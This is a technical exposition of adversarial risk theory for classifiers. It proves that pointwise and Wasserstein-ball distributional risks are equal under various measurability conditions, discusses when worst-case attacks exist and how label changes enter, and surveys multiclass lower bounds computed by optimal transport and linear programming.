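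To see why, let $E$ be the set of points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $A$, which contains every point where the expansions differ. Take a point $e$ in $E$ and a radius $r\le\varepsilon$. Some point $a$ of $A$ lies within $\varepsilon+r/4$ of $e$. Go a distance $r/2$ from $e$ towards $a$, and draw a ball of radius $r/4$ around the point reached. The ball lies within $r$ of $e$, and each of its points $y$ satisfies

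$$\|y-a\|\ \le\ \tfrac r4+\|e-a\|-\tfrac r2\ <\ \varepsilon .$$

All these points are closer than $\varepsilon$ to $A$, so none of them belongs to $E$. Every small ball around a point of $E$ therefore contains a hole that takes up at least $(1/4)^d$ of the ball's volume. Sets with such holes at every small scale are called porous. By Lebesgue's density theorem, a set of positive volume fills nearly all of any sufficiently small ball around almost every point in it. $E$ fills at most a fraction $1 - (1/4)^d$ of any small ball around any of its points, so its volume is zero.

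The argument also works for decision regions that are only Lebesgue measurable, that is, regions that differ from a Borel set by a subset of a Borel set of volume zero. The exact expansion contains the open expansion (the points at distance less than $\varepsilon$ from the region) and is contained in the closed expansion. The open and closed expansions are Borel and differ by a set of volume zero, so the exact expansion is Lebesgue measurable.

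Pydi and Jog overstate the result when they say that the risk is then well defined for arbitrary distributions on $\mathbb R^d$. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly along a segment in the plane. Let $A$ be a subset of a parallel segment at distance $\varepsilon$, so irregular that its length is undefined. Its area is zero, so it is Lebesgue measurable in the plane. But $A^\varepsilon$ meets the first segment in an exact copy of $A$, whose probability under the class distribution is undefined. The risk is well defined if the class distributions have densities, and for Borel regions it is well defined even without that restriction.

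### Equality without continuity

Now that the expectation of $\phi_\varepsilon$ is defined, it is at least as large as the distributional risk because, as shown earlier, no distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball has an expected loss above it.

The other direction requires attacks that come close to the supremum at every input. A measurable selection theorem supplies them. For any upper semi-analytic loss and any $\delta>0$, there is a universally measurable map $m_\delta$ with

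$$d(x,m_\delta(x))\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi(m_\delta(x))\ge\phi_\varepsilon(x)-\delta\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

(Where $\phi_\varepsilon(x)$ is infinite, the map picks a replacement with a loss of at least $1/\delta$ instead.) Applying the map to inputs drawn from $\mu$ produces a distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball, because no input moves further than $\varepsilon$. If the expected worst-case loss is finite, this distribution comes within $\delta$ of it. Letting $\delta$ go to zero gives

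$$\sup_{W_\infty(\mu,\mu')\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu'}[\phi(x)]=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[\phi_\varepsilon(x)],$$

and the equality also holds when both sides are infinite. Averaging over the labels then shows that the distributional risk equals the pointwise risk in its usual form, with the supremum inside the expectation.

Pydi and Jog state this equality for upper semi-analytic losses. They extend it to the risks for transport maps and Markov kernels only when the loss is upper semicontinuous, but their proof implies that all four risks are equal for every upper semi-analytic loss. The attacks $m_\delta$ are transport maps, so maps alone can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to the expected supremum. The risk for kernels lies between the risk for maps and the risk for distributions, so it equals them too.

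The maps $m_\delta$ may not be Borel. In $\mathbb R^d$, Frank and Niles-Weed replace each one with a Borel map that equals it with probability one, so the equality holds for every Borel function. The gap in their measurability proof doesn't affect this result.

Continuity is sufficient for the equality but not necessary, since the two risks can be equal even when the loss is discontinuous everywhere. Suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, and the loss is 1 at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones. Without an attack, the expected loss is zero, since a uniform draw is irrational with probability one. For any budget $\varepsilon>0$, every input has a rational number within distance $\varepsilon$, so the pointwise risk is 1. A distributional attacker can match this by rounding each input down to a multiple of $1/N$, with $N$ large enough that $1/N\le\varepsilon$. This puts all the mass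 on rational points and moves none of it further than $\varepsilon$.

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves an earlier version of the equality, assuming that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. Under either assumption, every input in $\mathbb R^d$ has a replacement that maximizes the loss, and the proof starts from an attack that picks one. The proof doesn't need the assumption if it uses nearly optimal attacks instead.

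Zhang and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for their duality formula, which they call the "interchangeability principle". Consider the loss at $x'$ minus a multiple of the cost of moving mass from $x$ to $x'$, as a function of $(x,x')$. The principle is that the supremum of this function over $x'$ is measurable in $x$, and that the expected supremum equals the function's highest expectation over all joint distributions in which $x$ has distribution $\mu$. The duality formula holds at every positive radius exactly when the principle holds for every positive multiple.

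The $W_\infty$ equality follows from setting the transport cost to zero for distances up to $\varepsilon$ and to infinity for larger distances. Only distributions in the $W_\infty$ ball then have a finite transport cost, and that cost is zero, so the size of the transport budget does not matter. The duality formula reduces to the expected value of $\phi_\varepsilon$. Kuhn and colleagues similarly describe the $W_\infty$ ball as a transport ball of radius zero.

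### When a worst attack exists

Sometimes an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the adversarial risk but never reach it, as in the earlier example of a loss that rises and then drops to 0. Suppose all of a class is at 0, the budget is 1, and the loss is $x$ for $0\le x<1$ and 0 everywhere else. Both adversarial risks are 1, but no map, kernel or distribution reaches this value, because the loss is below 1 at every point.

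Attacks that move the class to $1-1/n$ converge to the point mass at 1, which is also in the $W_\infty$ ball, but the loss at 1 is 0. If the loss at that point were 1 instead, both risks would stay the same and moving the class to 1 would be a worst attack.

Upper semicontinuity rules out such downward jumps. On $\mathbb R^d$, some measurable map then sends each input to a worst replacement, and applying this map to the inputs gives a worst-case distribution inside the $W_\infty$ ball.

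Pydi and Jog state this for every complete separable metric space, but their proof assumes that closed balls are compact, which is false in infinite dimensions. For example, take infinitely many perpendicular unit vectors $e_1,e_2,\dots$ in a Hilbert space. Let the loss be continuous, and zero except for a narrow bump around each $e_n$ that peaks at $e_n$ with height $1-1/n$. An attacker who starts at the origin with a budget of 1 can reach every peak. The two risks are equal, but there is no worst attack, because the attacker can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

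The 0-1 loss needs a separate argument because it is almost never upper semicontinuous for both labels. The function that is 1 on a set and 0 elsewhere is upper semicontinuous only if the set is closed. If a binary classifier assigns label 1 exactly on $A$, it misclassifies class 0 on $A$ and class 1 outside $A$, so both $A$ and its complement would have to be closed. In $\mathbb R^d$ this happens only if $A$ is empty or the whole space, which means the classifier gives every input the same label.

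A worst attack exists for the 0-1 loss because the loss takes only two values. If the supremum over a ball is 1, some point in the ball must have a loss of 1, since otherwise the supremum would be 0. Choosing $\delta=1/2$ in the selection theorem therefore gives a map that attains the supremum at every input. This works for any Borel decision region, even if closed balls aren't compact. It also works for other losses with finitely many values, if $\delta$ is smaller than the smallest gap between two values.

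For Lebesgue measurable regions, Pydi and Jog instead use Choquet capacities to show that a worst distribution exists, but their method doesn't produce a map. If the class has a density, one can construct a map directly from a countable subset $D$ of the error region $A$ that comes arbitrarily close to every point of $A$. With the points of $D$ numbered, the map sends each input that is less than $\varepsilon$ from $D$ to the first point of $D$ within that distance, and leaves the other inputs where they are. The inputs sent to $D$ make up all of $A^\varepsilon$ except a set of volume zero, so the attack causes an error with probability $\mu(A^\varepsilon)$, the most that any attack can achieve.

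The table lists the conditions from Pydi and Jog, with the amendments above. "All four risks" means the expected supremum and the risks for maps, kernels and distributions in the $W_\infty$ ball.

| Loss as a function of the input | Setting | Which risks are equal | Is there always a worst attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, Borel decision region | Any complete separable metric space | All four | Yes, a transport map |
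| 0-1 loss, Lebesgue measurable decision region | $\mathbb R^d$, classes with densities | All four, and the risk for the closed expansion | Yes, a transport map |
| Upper semi-analytic, including every Borel loss | Any complete separable metric space | All four | No |
| Lebesgue measurable | $\mathbb R^d$, classes with densities | All four | No |
| Upper semicontinuous | $\mathbb R^d$ | All four | Yes, a transport map |

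In the two Lebesgue rows, the attacker may use only distributions under which the loss is measurable. The row for general Lebesgue measurable losses follows from applying the construction with $D$ to the sets where the loss exceeds $\delta$, $2\delta$, $3\delta$ and so on.

### Continuous losses and predictors

*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk Under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) proves the equality under stronger assumptions, as a first step towards error bounds for finite samples. The predictor $f$ assigns a real number to each input $x\in[0,1]^d$, and the loss $\ell(f(x),y)\ge 0$ compares that number with a response $y\in[-1,1]$, which may vary continuously. Both $\ell$ and $f$ are continuous. The attacker may change each coordinate of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ without leaving the cube $[0,1]^d$, and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of allowed replacements.

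Write $P$ for the distribution of examples $Z=(X,Y)$. A lemma in the paper provides a measurable function $T^*$ that picks a worst replacement for every example $z=(x,y)$:

$$T^*(z)\in B_\varepsilon(x),\qquad \ell\big(f(T^*(z)),y\big)=\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

Let $P^*$ be the distribution of $(T^*(Z),Y)$. The lemma also states that $W_\infty(P^*,P)\le\varepsilon$ and that the pointwise risk of $f$ under $P$ equals its ordinary expected loss under $P^*$.

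To prove the lemma, Liu and colleagues turn the attacker's problem into a minimisation. They take an upper bound $M$ on the loss and, for each $z$, minimise $M-\ell(f(x'),y')$ over the pairs $(x',y')$ with $x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)$ and $y'=y$. Continuity ensures that a minimum exists. Aumann's measurable selection principle implies that the minimum value is a measurable function of $z$ and that some measurable rule picks a minimiser. Since this rule can't change the response, it has the form $(T^*(z),y)$. Pairing each example with its replacement gives a coupling of $P$ and $P^*$ that moves no example further than $\varepsilon$, which proves the bound on $W_\infty$. Taking the expectation of the equation for $T^*$ gives the statement about the risk.

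Their theorem compares the pointwise risk with a distribution-perturbing adversary. This adversary may choose any distribution $Q$ of examples that leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged and satisfies $W_\infty(Q_y,P_y)\le\varepsilon$ for every $y$, where $Q_y$ and $P_y$ are the distributions of the inputs given the response $y$. The theorem says that

$$\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{X'\in B_\varepsilon(X)}\ell(f(X'),Y)\Big]=\sup_Q\ \mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

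The left side is at most the right side because it is the expected loss under $P^*$, which is one of the permitted distributions. $P^*$ is permitted because, for each fixed $y$, the rule $T^*$ turns $P_y$ into $P^*_y$ without moving any input further than $\varepsilon$.

For the opposite inequality, take any permitted $Q$. For each $y$, some coupling pairs every perturbed input $\widetilde X$ with an original input $X$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, so

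$$\mathbb E_{\widetilde X\sim Q_y}\big[\ell(f(\widetilde X),y)\big]\le \mathbb E_{X\sim P_y}\Big[\sup_{X'\in B_\varepsilon(X)}\ell(f(X'),y)\Big].$$

Averaging over the responses, which have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, completes the proof.

The lemma also requires the input domain to be closed, a condition that Liu and colleagues don't state. Suppose the domain is $[0,1)$, the prediction is $f(x)=x$, the response is 0 and the loss is $|f(x)-y|$. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker who starts at 0.95 can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 1 but can't make it equal 1, so $T^*$ doesn't exist. The two risks are still equal, because the result for Borel losses doesn't depend on there being a maximiser.

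What continuity adds is therefore an explicit worst-case distribution, $P^*$, inside the ball. For a linear classifier, one can write it down. Let the labels be $-1$ and $1$, let $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and use the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, a common training loss that penalises predictions with the wrong sign or too small a margin. The attacker wants $y\,(w\cdot x)$ to be as small as possible. If the inputs are at least $\varepsilon$ from the edges of the cube, the best attack is to move every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers this product:

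$$T^*(x,y)=x-\varepsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w).$$

With $w=(2,-1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, every input of class 1 moves by $(-0.1,0.1)$ and every input of class $-1$ by $(0.1,-0.1)$. In the worst-case distribution, each class shifts without changing shape. The product $yf(x)$ falls by $0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$ for every example.

Liu and colleagues also use $T^*$ to bound how much an attack can raise the expected loss. Suppose the prediction changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and the loss changes by at most $L_\ell$ per unit change in the prediction. Since $T^*$ moves no input further than $\varepsilon$, the attack raises the expected loss by at most $L_\ell L_f\varepsilon$. In the linear example, $L_\ell=1$ and $L_f=3$, so the bound is 0.3. The attack reaches this bound if $yf(x)\le1$ for every example, because the hinge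 loss on each example then rises by 0.3.

The theorem covers many training losses, but not the error rate of the classifier obtained by thresholding $f$, because the 0-1 loss jumps at the threshold. For the error rate, the argument for two-valued losses proves both the equality and the existence of a worst attack.

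## How labels enter: several classes, continuous responses and label changes

When label changes are forbidden, a single Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution allows the same attacks as a separate ball for each class at $p=\infty$, and more attacks at finite $p$. Both facts follow from how the joint distance splits into distances within the classes.

### One ball per class or one ball for all classes

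For the single ball, the distance between two examples is

$$\delta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}d(x,x') & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\ne y'.\end{cases}$$

Take a coupling of $\rho$ and another joint distribution $\rho'$ that has a finite cost. It changes labels with probability zero, so $\rho'$ must give every label the same probability as $\rho$ does. Conditioning the coupling on a label $y$ gives a coupling $\pi_y$ of $\rho_{x|y}$ and $\rho'_{x|y}$. Conversely, any choice of one coupling per label combines into a coupling of the joint distributions, with cost $\sum_y\rho_y(y)\,\mathbb E_{\pi_y}[d(x,x')^p]$. Each term depends only on its own coupling, so we can minimise the terms separately:

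$$W_p^p(\rho,\rho')=\sum_y\rho_y(y)\,W_p^p(\rho_{x|y},\rho'_{x|y}).$$

For $W_\infty$, the furthest distance under the combined plan is the largest of the furthest distances within the classes. Separate minimisation now gives

$$W_\infty(\rho,\rho')=\max_{y:\,\rho_y(y)>0}W_\infty(\rho_{x|y},\rho'_{x|y}).$$

The joint $W_\infty$ ball imposes the same constraint as the separate balls, because a maximum is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when every term is. But a weighted average can stay below $\varepsilon^p$ even if one of its terms is far above $\varepsilon^p$.

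An attacker who uses the whole joint budget on a class with probability $q$ can move that class by $\varepsilon/q^{1/p}$. With two equally likely classes and $p=1$, this is the shift of $2\varepsilon$ mentioned earlier. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, the shift is $100\varepsilon$ at $p=1$, $10\varepsilon$ at $p=2$ and about $1.05\varepsilon$ at $p=100$.

The larger ball can raise the risk. Suppose two classes are equally likely, class 0 is at −1.5, class 1 is at 3, and the classifier's boundary is at 0. Let $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. With a separate budget for each class, the attacker can move two thirds of class 0 and one third of class 1 across the boundary, for a risk of 1/2. With a joint budget, the attacker moves all of class 0 first. This uses 0.75 of the budget, since class 0 is half of the data, and the remaining 0.25 is enough to move a twelfth of the data across from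 class 1. The risk is then about 0.58. A pointwise attacker with a budget of 1 can't reach the boundary from either class, so the pointwise risk is zero.

### A continuous response

If the label set is finite, the kernels that Pydi and Jog construct separately for each label automatically form a pointwise attack, because every function on a finite set is measurable.

In regression, the response $y$ is a real number, and each value of $y$ may have probability zero. This causes two difficulties. The first is that the joint distribution $P$ determines the conditional distributions $P_y$ only for almost every $y$. For example, if $y$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, replacing $P_0$ with any other distribution leaves $P$ unchanged. The theorem of Liu and colleagues, which extends the equality to continuous responses, requires $W_\infty(Q_y,P_y)\le\varepsilon$ for every $y$, but this must be read as "for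 almost every $y$".

The other difficulty is that the chosen couplings must depend measurably on $y$. Suppose that for every $y$ the inputs are at 0 or 1 with equal probability, the budget is 1 and the attack leaves this distribution unchanged. For each $y$, one valid coupling leaves the inputs in place and another swaps the two points. A rule that swaps them exactly when $y$ belongs to some non-measurable set is valid for each $y$ taken alone, but it is not a measurable function of $x$ and $y$ together, so it doesn't define an attack with an expected loss.

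A measurable selection theorem can supply couplings that vary measurably with $y$, but Liu and colleagues don't need one because they compare expected losses instead of building an attack. For each $y$, as described earlier, the expected loss under $Q_y$ is at most the expected worst-case loss under $P_y$. They use the coupling only to prove this inequality. Both sides are measurable functions of $y$, so the inequality can be integrated over $y$ even if the couplings don't vary measurably with $y$. Only the opposite inequality requires an attack, and a single rule $T^*(x,y)$, measurable in both arguments, handles all responses.

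Whether the two risks are equal also depends on how much changing the response adds to the joint distance. Liu and colleagues define a joint distance by adding $|y_1-y_2|$ to the distance between the inputs, but their theorem uses the stricter set of attacks that fix the distribution of $y$ and bound the change in each conditional distribution. The equality would fail if only the joint distance were bounded. For example, if $f$ is always 0 and the loss is $|f(x)-y|$, changing the inputs has no effect on the loss, but an attacker who may also shift the response by $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by $\varepsilon$ wherever the range of $y$ leaves room.

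Even if the distribution of $y$ stays the same, the joint distance can be small when the inputs change a lot. Let $y$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and cut the interval into ten stripes of equal width. Let the input $x$ be 0 on the odd stripes and 1 on the even ones, and let the attack exchange the two values. The attack moves the input by 1 for every $y$. But a coupling can match each stripe with its neighbour, which changes $y$ by 0.1 and leaves $x$ unchanged, so the joint $W_\infty$ distance is at most 0.1.

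*Y-Diagonal Couplings* (2023), which concerns the approximation of conditional distributions in Bayesian inference, states that in general the joint $W_1$ distance is at most the average of the conditional $W_1$ distances. It then allows only couplings that leave $y$ unchanged, which turns the inequality into an equality. *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* (2024) relaxes this restriction to allow small changes in $y$, and relates the strict version to the limit in which the penalty for changing $y$ grows without bound.

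With an infinite cost for changing $y$, only the question of shared budgets remains. Linear regression with squared loss shows its effect at $p=2$. Let $r=y-x\cdot\theta$ be the prediction error and let $a=\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$, the most by which moving an input a distance $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction. Mehrabi and colleagues proved that the risk over the joint $W_2$ ball is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb E[r^2]}+a\Big)^2 .$$

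Applying the formula to one response at a time and averaging gives the risk for separate $W_2$ balls. A pointwise attacker adds $a$ to every $|r|$. All three risks therefore have the form $\mathbb E[r^2]+2am+a^2$, where $m$ depends on how freely the attacker can share the budget:

| Attacker | $m$ | Risk in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, or $W_\infty$ | $\mathbb E\lvert r\rvert$ | 19 |
| A separate $W_2$ ball for each $y$ | $\mathbb E_y\sqrt{\mathbb E[r^2\mid y]}$ | 20 |
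| One joint $W_2$ ball | $\sqrt{\mathbb E[r^2]}$ | 21.2 |

In the example, $a=1$ and the response takes two values equally often. For one value, $|r|$ is 1 or 7 with equal probability, and for the other, $|r|$ is always 1. Sharing the budget among inputs with the same response adds 1 to the risk, and sharing it across responses adds another 1.2.

### When the attacker may change labels

An infinite cost for changing a label assumes that the labels in the data are right. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, set a finite price instead. Their labels are $-1$ and $1$, and their distance between examples is

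$$\|x-x'\|+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,|y-y'|,$$

so that flipping a label costs $\kappa$. The attacker chooses any distribution in the $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the $N$ training examples.

Such a ball contains attacks that can't be reproduced by changing the inputs alone. Suppose a classifier always predicts label 1, and 90% of the examples have that label. Its error rate is 0.1, however far the attacker moves the inputs. With $\kappa=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the attacker can flip the labels of a fifth of the data and raise the error rate to 0.3.

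Logistic regression scores a weight vector $\beta$ by the log loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,(\beta\cdot x)$ is the margin, positive when the prediction is right. Flipping the label changes $m$ to $-m$, which raises the loss by exactly $m$. The worst-case loss over the ball is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|\beta\|_*}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\;m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big\},$$

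where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm and $\lambda$ is the price per unit of budget. At this price a flip costs $\lambda\kappa$, so it pays only on examples with a larger margin than that. If $\lambda\kappa=2$, flipping an example with margin 5 gains the attacker a net 3. The attacker therefore flips the labels of the examples that the classifier gets right most confidently.

As $\kappa$ grows, the last sum vanishes and $\lambda$ falls to $\|\beta\|_*$. The problem becomes ordinary logistic regression with the penalty $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

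Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues recommend a finite $\kappa$ for most applications. They argue that an infinite $\kappa$ amounts to a belief that the input determines the label, because the classes could not overlap under any distribution in the ball. This is not quite right, because with one example of each label, at 0 and at 1, an attacker with a budget of 1/2 can move both inputs to 1/2, where the classes overlap completely. An infinite $\kappa$ does fix the share of each label. If half the population has each label, a random sample of 100 has exactly 50 of each only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, the true distribution lies outside the ball around the sample, however large the radius.

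Under $W_\infty$, a finite penalty $\kappa$ for changing a label either prevents all label changes or allows all of them. If $\kappa>\varepsilon$, no plan within the budget flips any label, and the ball is the same as for $\kappa=\infty$. If $\kappa\le\varepsilon$, the attacker can flip every label, so every binary classifier has an adversarial risk of 1 under the 0-1 loss. The distributional risk still equals a pointwise risk, provided the pointwise attacker can change labels under the same condition. This follows from the earlier theorem, with the pair $(x,y)$ treated as the input.

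*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) combines the two kinds of attack. It puts a pointwise attack on the inputs inside the loss and keeps a finite $\kappa$ in the Wasserstein ball around the data.

### The true label of a moved input

The two conventions for scoring a moved input, by its original label or by the correct label at the new location, can give quite different risks. Let $c$ be the function that gives each input its true label, and let $h$ be the classifier. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) compares two definitions of the risk:

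$$\begin{aligned}\text{constant-in-the-ball:}\quad&\Pr_x\big[\exists\,x'\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(x')\ne c(x)\big],\\ \text{exact-in-the-ball:}\quad&\Pr_x\big[\exists\,x'\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(x')\ne c(x')\big].\end{aligned}$$

Other authors call the constant-in-the-ball risk the corrupted-instance risk, and the exact-in-the-ball risk the error-region risk. In the earlier example, inputs are spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, the true boundary is at 0 and the budget is 0.1. If the classifier's boundary is also at 0, the constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.1 and the exact-in-the-ball risk is zero. If the classifier's boundary moves to 0.05, the constant-in-the-ball risk stays at 0.1, because the attacker reaches fewer inputs of class 0 but equally many more of class 1. The exact-in-the-ball risk rises to 0.125, because the classifier is now wrong between 0 and 0.05, and an eighth of all inputs lie within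 0.1 of that interval.

The constant-in-the-ball risk is easier to measure because it requires only the labels in the data. But as Pydi and Jog note, it can be zero only if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that if the attacker can move any input anywhere, a constant function minimises this risk, while the true labelling still minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends the constant version for well-separated classes and the exact version when many inputs lie near the true boundary.

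The equality of the two adversarial risks applies to the constant-in-the-ball risk, which keeps each class's share of the data fixed. Under the exact convention, an input that crosses the true boundary changes class, so the shares can change. The class-wise balls exclude such changes.

If $h$ and $c$ are Borel functions, a similar equality does hold for the exact-in-the-ball risk, but with a single $W_\infty$ ball around the distribution of all inputs, regardless of class. The loss for this risk is 1 where $h(x')\ne c(x')$ and 0 elsewhere. It depends only on $x'$, so the result for Borel losses applies.

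### The lowest possible risk with several classes

With two classes, an ordinary transport problem between the class distributions determines the optimal adversarial risk, which is the same for both attackers. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim solved the $K$-class case for the 0-1 loss in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022).

They allow soft classifiers, which give each class $i$ a probability $f_i(x)$ at every input. The loss is $1-f_y(x)$, the chance of an error if one draws the predicted label from these probabilities. Let $\mu_i$ be the part of the data distribution that belongs to class $i$, with total mass equal to the probability of that class. For a pointwise budget $\varepsilon$, in spaces where closed balls are compact, the optimal risk $R^*$ satisfies

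$$1-R^*=\min\Big\{\lambda(\mathcal X)\;:\;\lambda\ge\widetilde\mu_i\ \text{ and }\ W_\infty(\mu_i,\widetilde\mu_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\Big\}.$$

Once the attacker has moved each $\mu_i$ to $\widetilde\mu_i$, the best classifier picks the class with the most mass at each point. Its success probability is the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that satisfies $\lambda \ge \widetilde\mu_i$ for every $i$. The attacker reduces this total by moving mass from different classes to the same points.

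The researchers then turn the minimum into a multimarginal transport problem, in which a plan couples $K$ distributions instead of two. The plan sorts the data into groups of at most $K$ examples, and the attacker solves a small version of the problem within each group. The solution and its dual give an optimal attack and an optimal classifier. García Trillos and colleagues warn that general-purpose algorithms may become too slow beyond four classes.

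Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, reached the same optimum for finite data sets by linear programming. They build a "conflict hypergraph" whose vertices are the examples. A hyperedge joins a set of examples from different classes if the attacker can move all of them to one common point. Let $p_v$ be the probability of example $v$, and $q_v$ the probability that a soft classifier gets it right under the worst attack. At a common point the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the $q_v$ on a hyperedge add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues show that these are the only constraints:

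$$1-R^*=\max_q\ \sum_v p_vq_v\quad\text{subject to } q\ge0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

Suppose there are three classes, with one example from each at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the three examples are equally likely. If the sides are shorter than about $1.73\varepsilon$, the attacker can move all three examples to the centre, and no classifier does better than guessing, so $R^*=2/3$. If the sides are between $1.73\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, the attacker can merge any two examples but not all three. The best classifier then gives probability 1/2 to each of the two classes that could have produced the input, and $R^*=1/2$.

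A hard classifier assigns one label to each input, so in this second case it can protect only one of the three examples and its risk is 2/3. With two classes, this gap never arises because some hard classifier is always optimal.

The attacker also gains from randomising here. The optimal attack sends half of each example's mass to each of its two meeting points, so $\lambda$ has mass 1/6 at each of three points and $1-R^*=1/2$. If the attacker had to announce a deterministic map in advance, only two examples could meet, and the best classifier for that map would err a third of the time. Randomising never helps against a fixed classifier, as shown earlier, but an attack that must work against every classifier may have to split mass.

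Dai and colleagues computed the optimum for attackers with a Euclidean budget on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). With three CIFAR-10 classes and 1,000 images per class, TRADES, a common adversarial training method, could not get the loss much below 0.6 at a budget where the optimal loss is near 0. They also looked up the best certified models, whose robustness comes with a proof, on a public leaderboard:

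| Data set | Budget | Loss of the best certified model | Optimal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The optimal losses are for the training images, so they show that some classifier could fit those images robustly, but not whether any classifier could do as well on new images.

For all ten classes the full linear program is too large to solve, so Dai and colleagues kept only hyperedges with up to two, three or four examples. Dropping constraints can only raise the classifier's best score, so the result is a lower bound on the risk. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, adding about 3 million hyperedges with three examples and 10 million with four did not change the bound. In the three-class problems, hyperedges with three examples made a difference only once the optimal loss exceeded 0.4. García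 Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, likewise found that leaving out interactions among many classes does no harm. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (2024) gives another algorithm for the same problem, and also covers attacks penalized by a transport cost instead of limited by a hard cap.

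Training a classifier usually means minimizing the cross-entropy loss, $-\log f_y(x)$, instead of the 0-1 loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to this and other convex losses. The cross-entropy is never smaller than $1-f_y(x)$, so the lower bounds for the 0-1 loss also hold for it, but they are loose. In the triangle example, the optimal cross-entropy is $\log 2\approx0.69$ when only pairs can meet and $\log 3\approx1.10$ when all three can, compared with 0.5 and 0.67 for the 0-1 loss.

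## Binary classification: the lowest achievable risk and the worst pair of distributions

An attacker can raise every classifier's error by moving inputs of different classes to the same point. If an input of class 0 and an input of class 1 are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. A classifier gives that point a single label, so it misclassifies one of the two inputs. The optimal adversarial risk therefore depends on how much of one class the attacker can pair with the other.

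Suppose two equally likely classes on the real line are distributed as $N(-1,1)$ for class 0 and $N(1,1)$ for class 1, and the attacker has a budget of $\varepsilon=0.5$. Without the attacker, the best classifier has its boundary at 0 and an error rate of 0.159. This is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on unperturbed data. With the attacker, the lowest achievable risk is 0.309.

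### The risk of a decision region

A binary classifier amounts to a decision region $A$, the set of inputs that it labels 1. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the class-conditional distributions. The error region is $A$ for class 0 and its complement $A^c$ for class 1, and the attacker can cause an error exactly on its expansion. With equally likely classes, the adversarial risk is therefore

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\tfrac12\,p_0(A^\varepsilon)+\tfrac12\,p_1\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\big).$$

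(For Borel regions both probabilities are well defined, as shown earlier.)

In the example, let $A=[0,\infty)$. Its expansion is $[-0.5,\infty)$, which has probability $Q(0.5)=0.309$ under $N(-1,1)$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. By symmetry, the attacker causes errors on the same share of class 1, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 0.309. To show that no other region does better, we need a lower bound that holds for every region.

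Let $A^{-\varepsilon}$ be the set of points whose whole $\varepsilon$-ball lies inside $A$. These are the points where a class 1 input is safe from the attacker. The risk becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\tfrac12\Big[1-\big(p_1(A^{-\varepsilon})-p_0(A^\varepsilon)\big)\Big],$$

and the best region is the one that makes the inner difference as large as possible.

That difference involves one contraction and one expansion of $A$. Pydi and Jog replace them with a single expansion by $2\varepsilon$:

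$$\sup_A\big\{p_1(A^{-\varepsilon})-p_0(A^\varepsilon)\big\}=\sup_B\big\{p_1(B)-p_0(B^{2\varepsilon})\big\},$$

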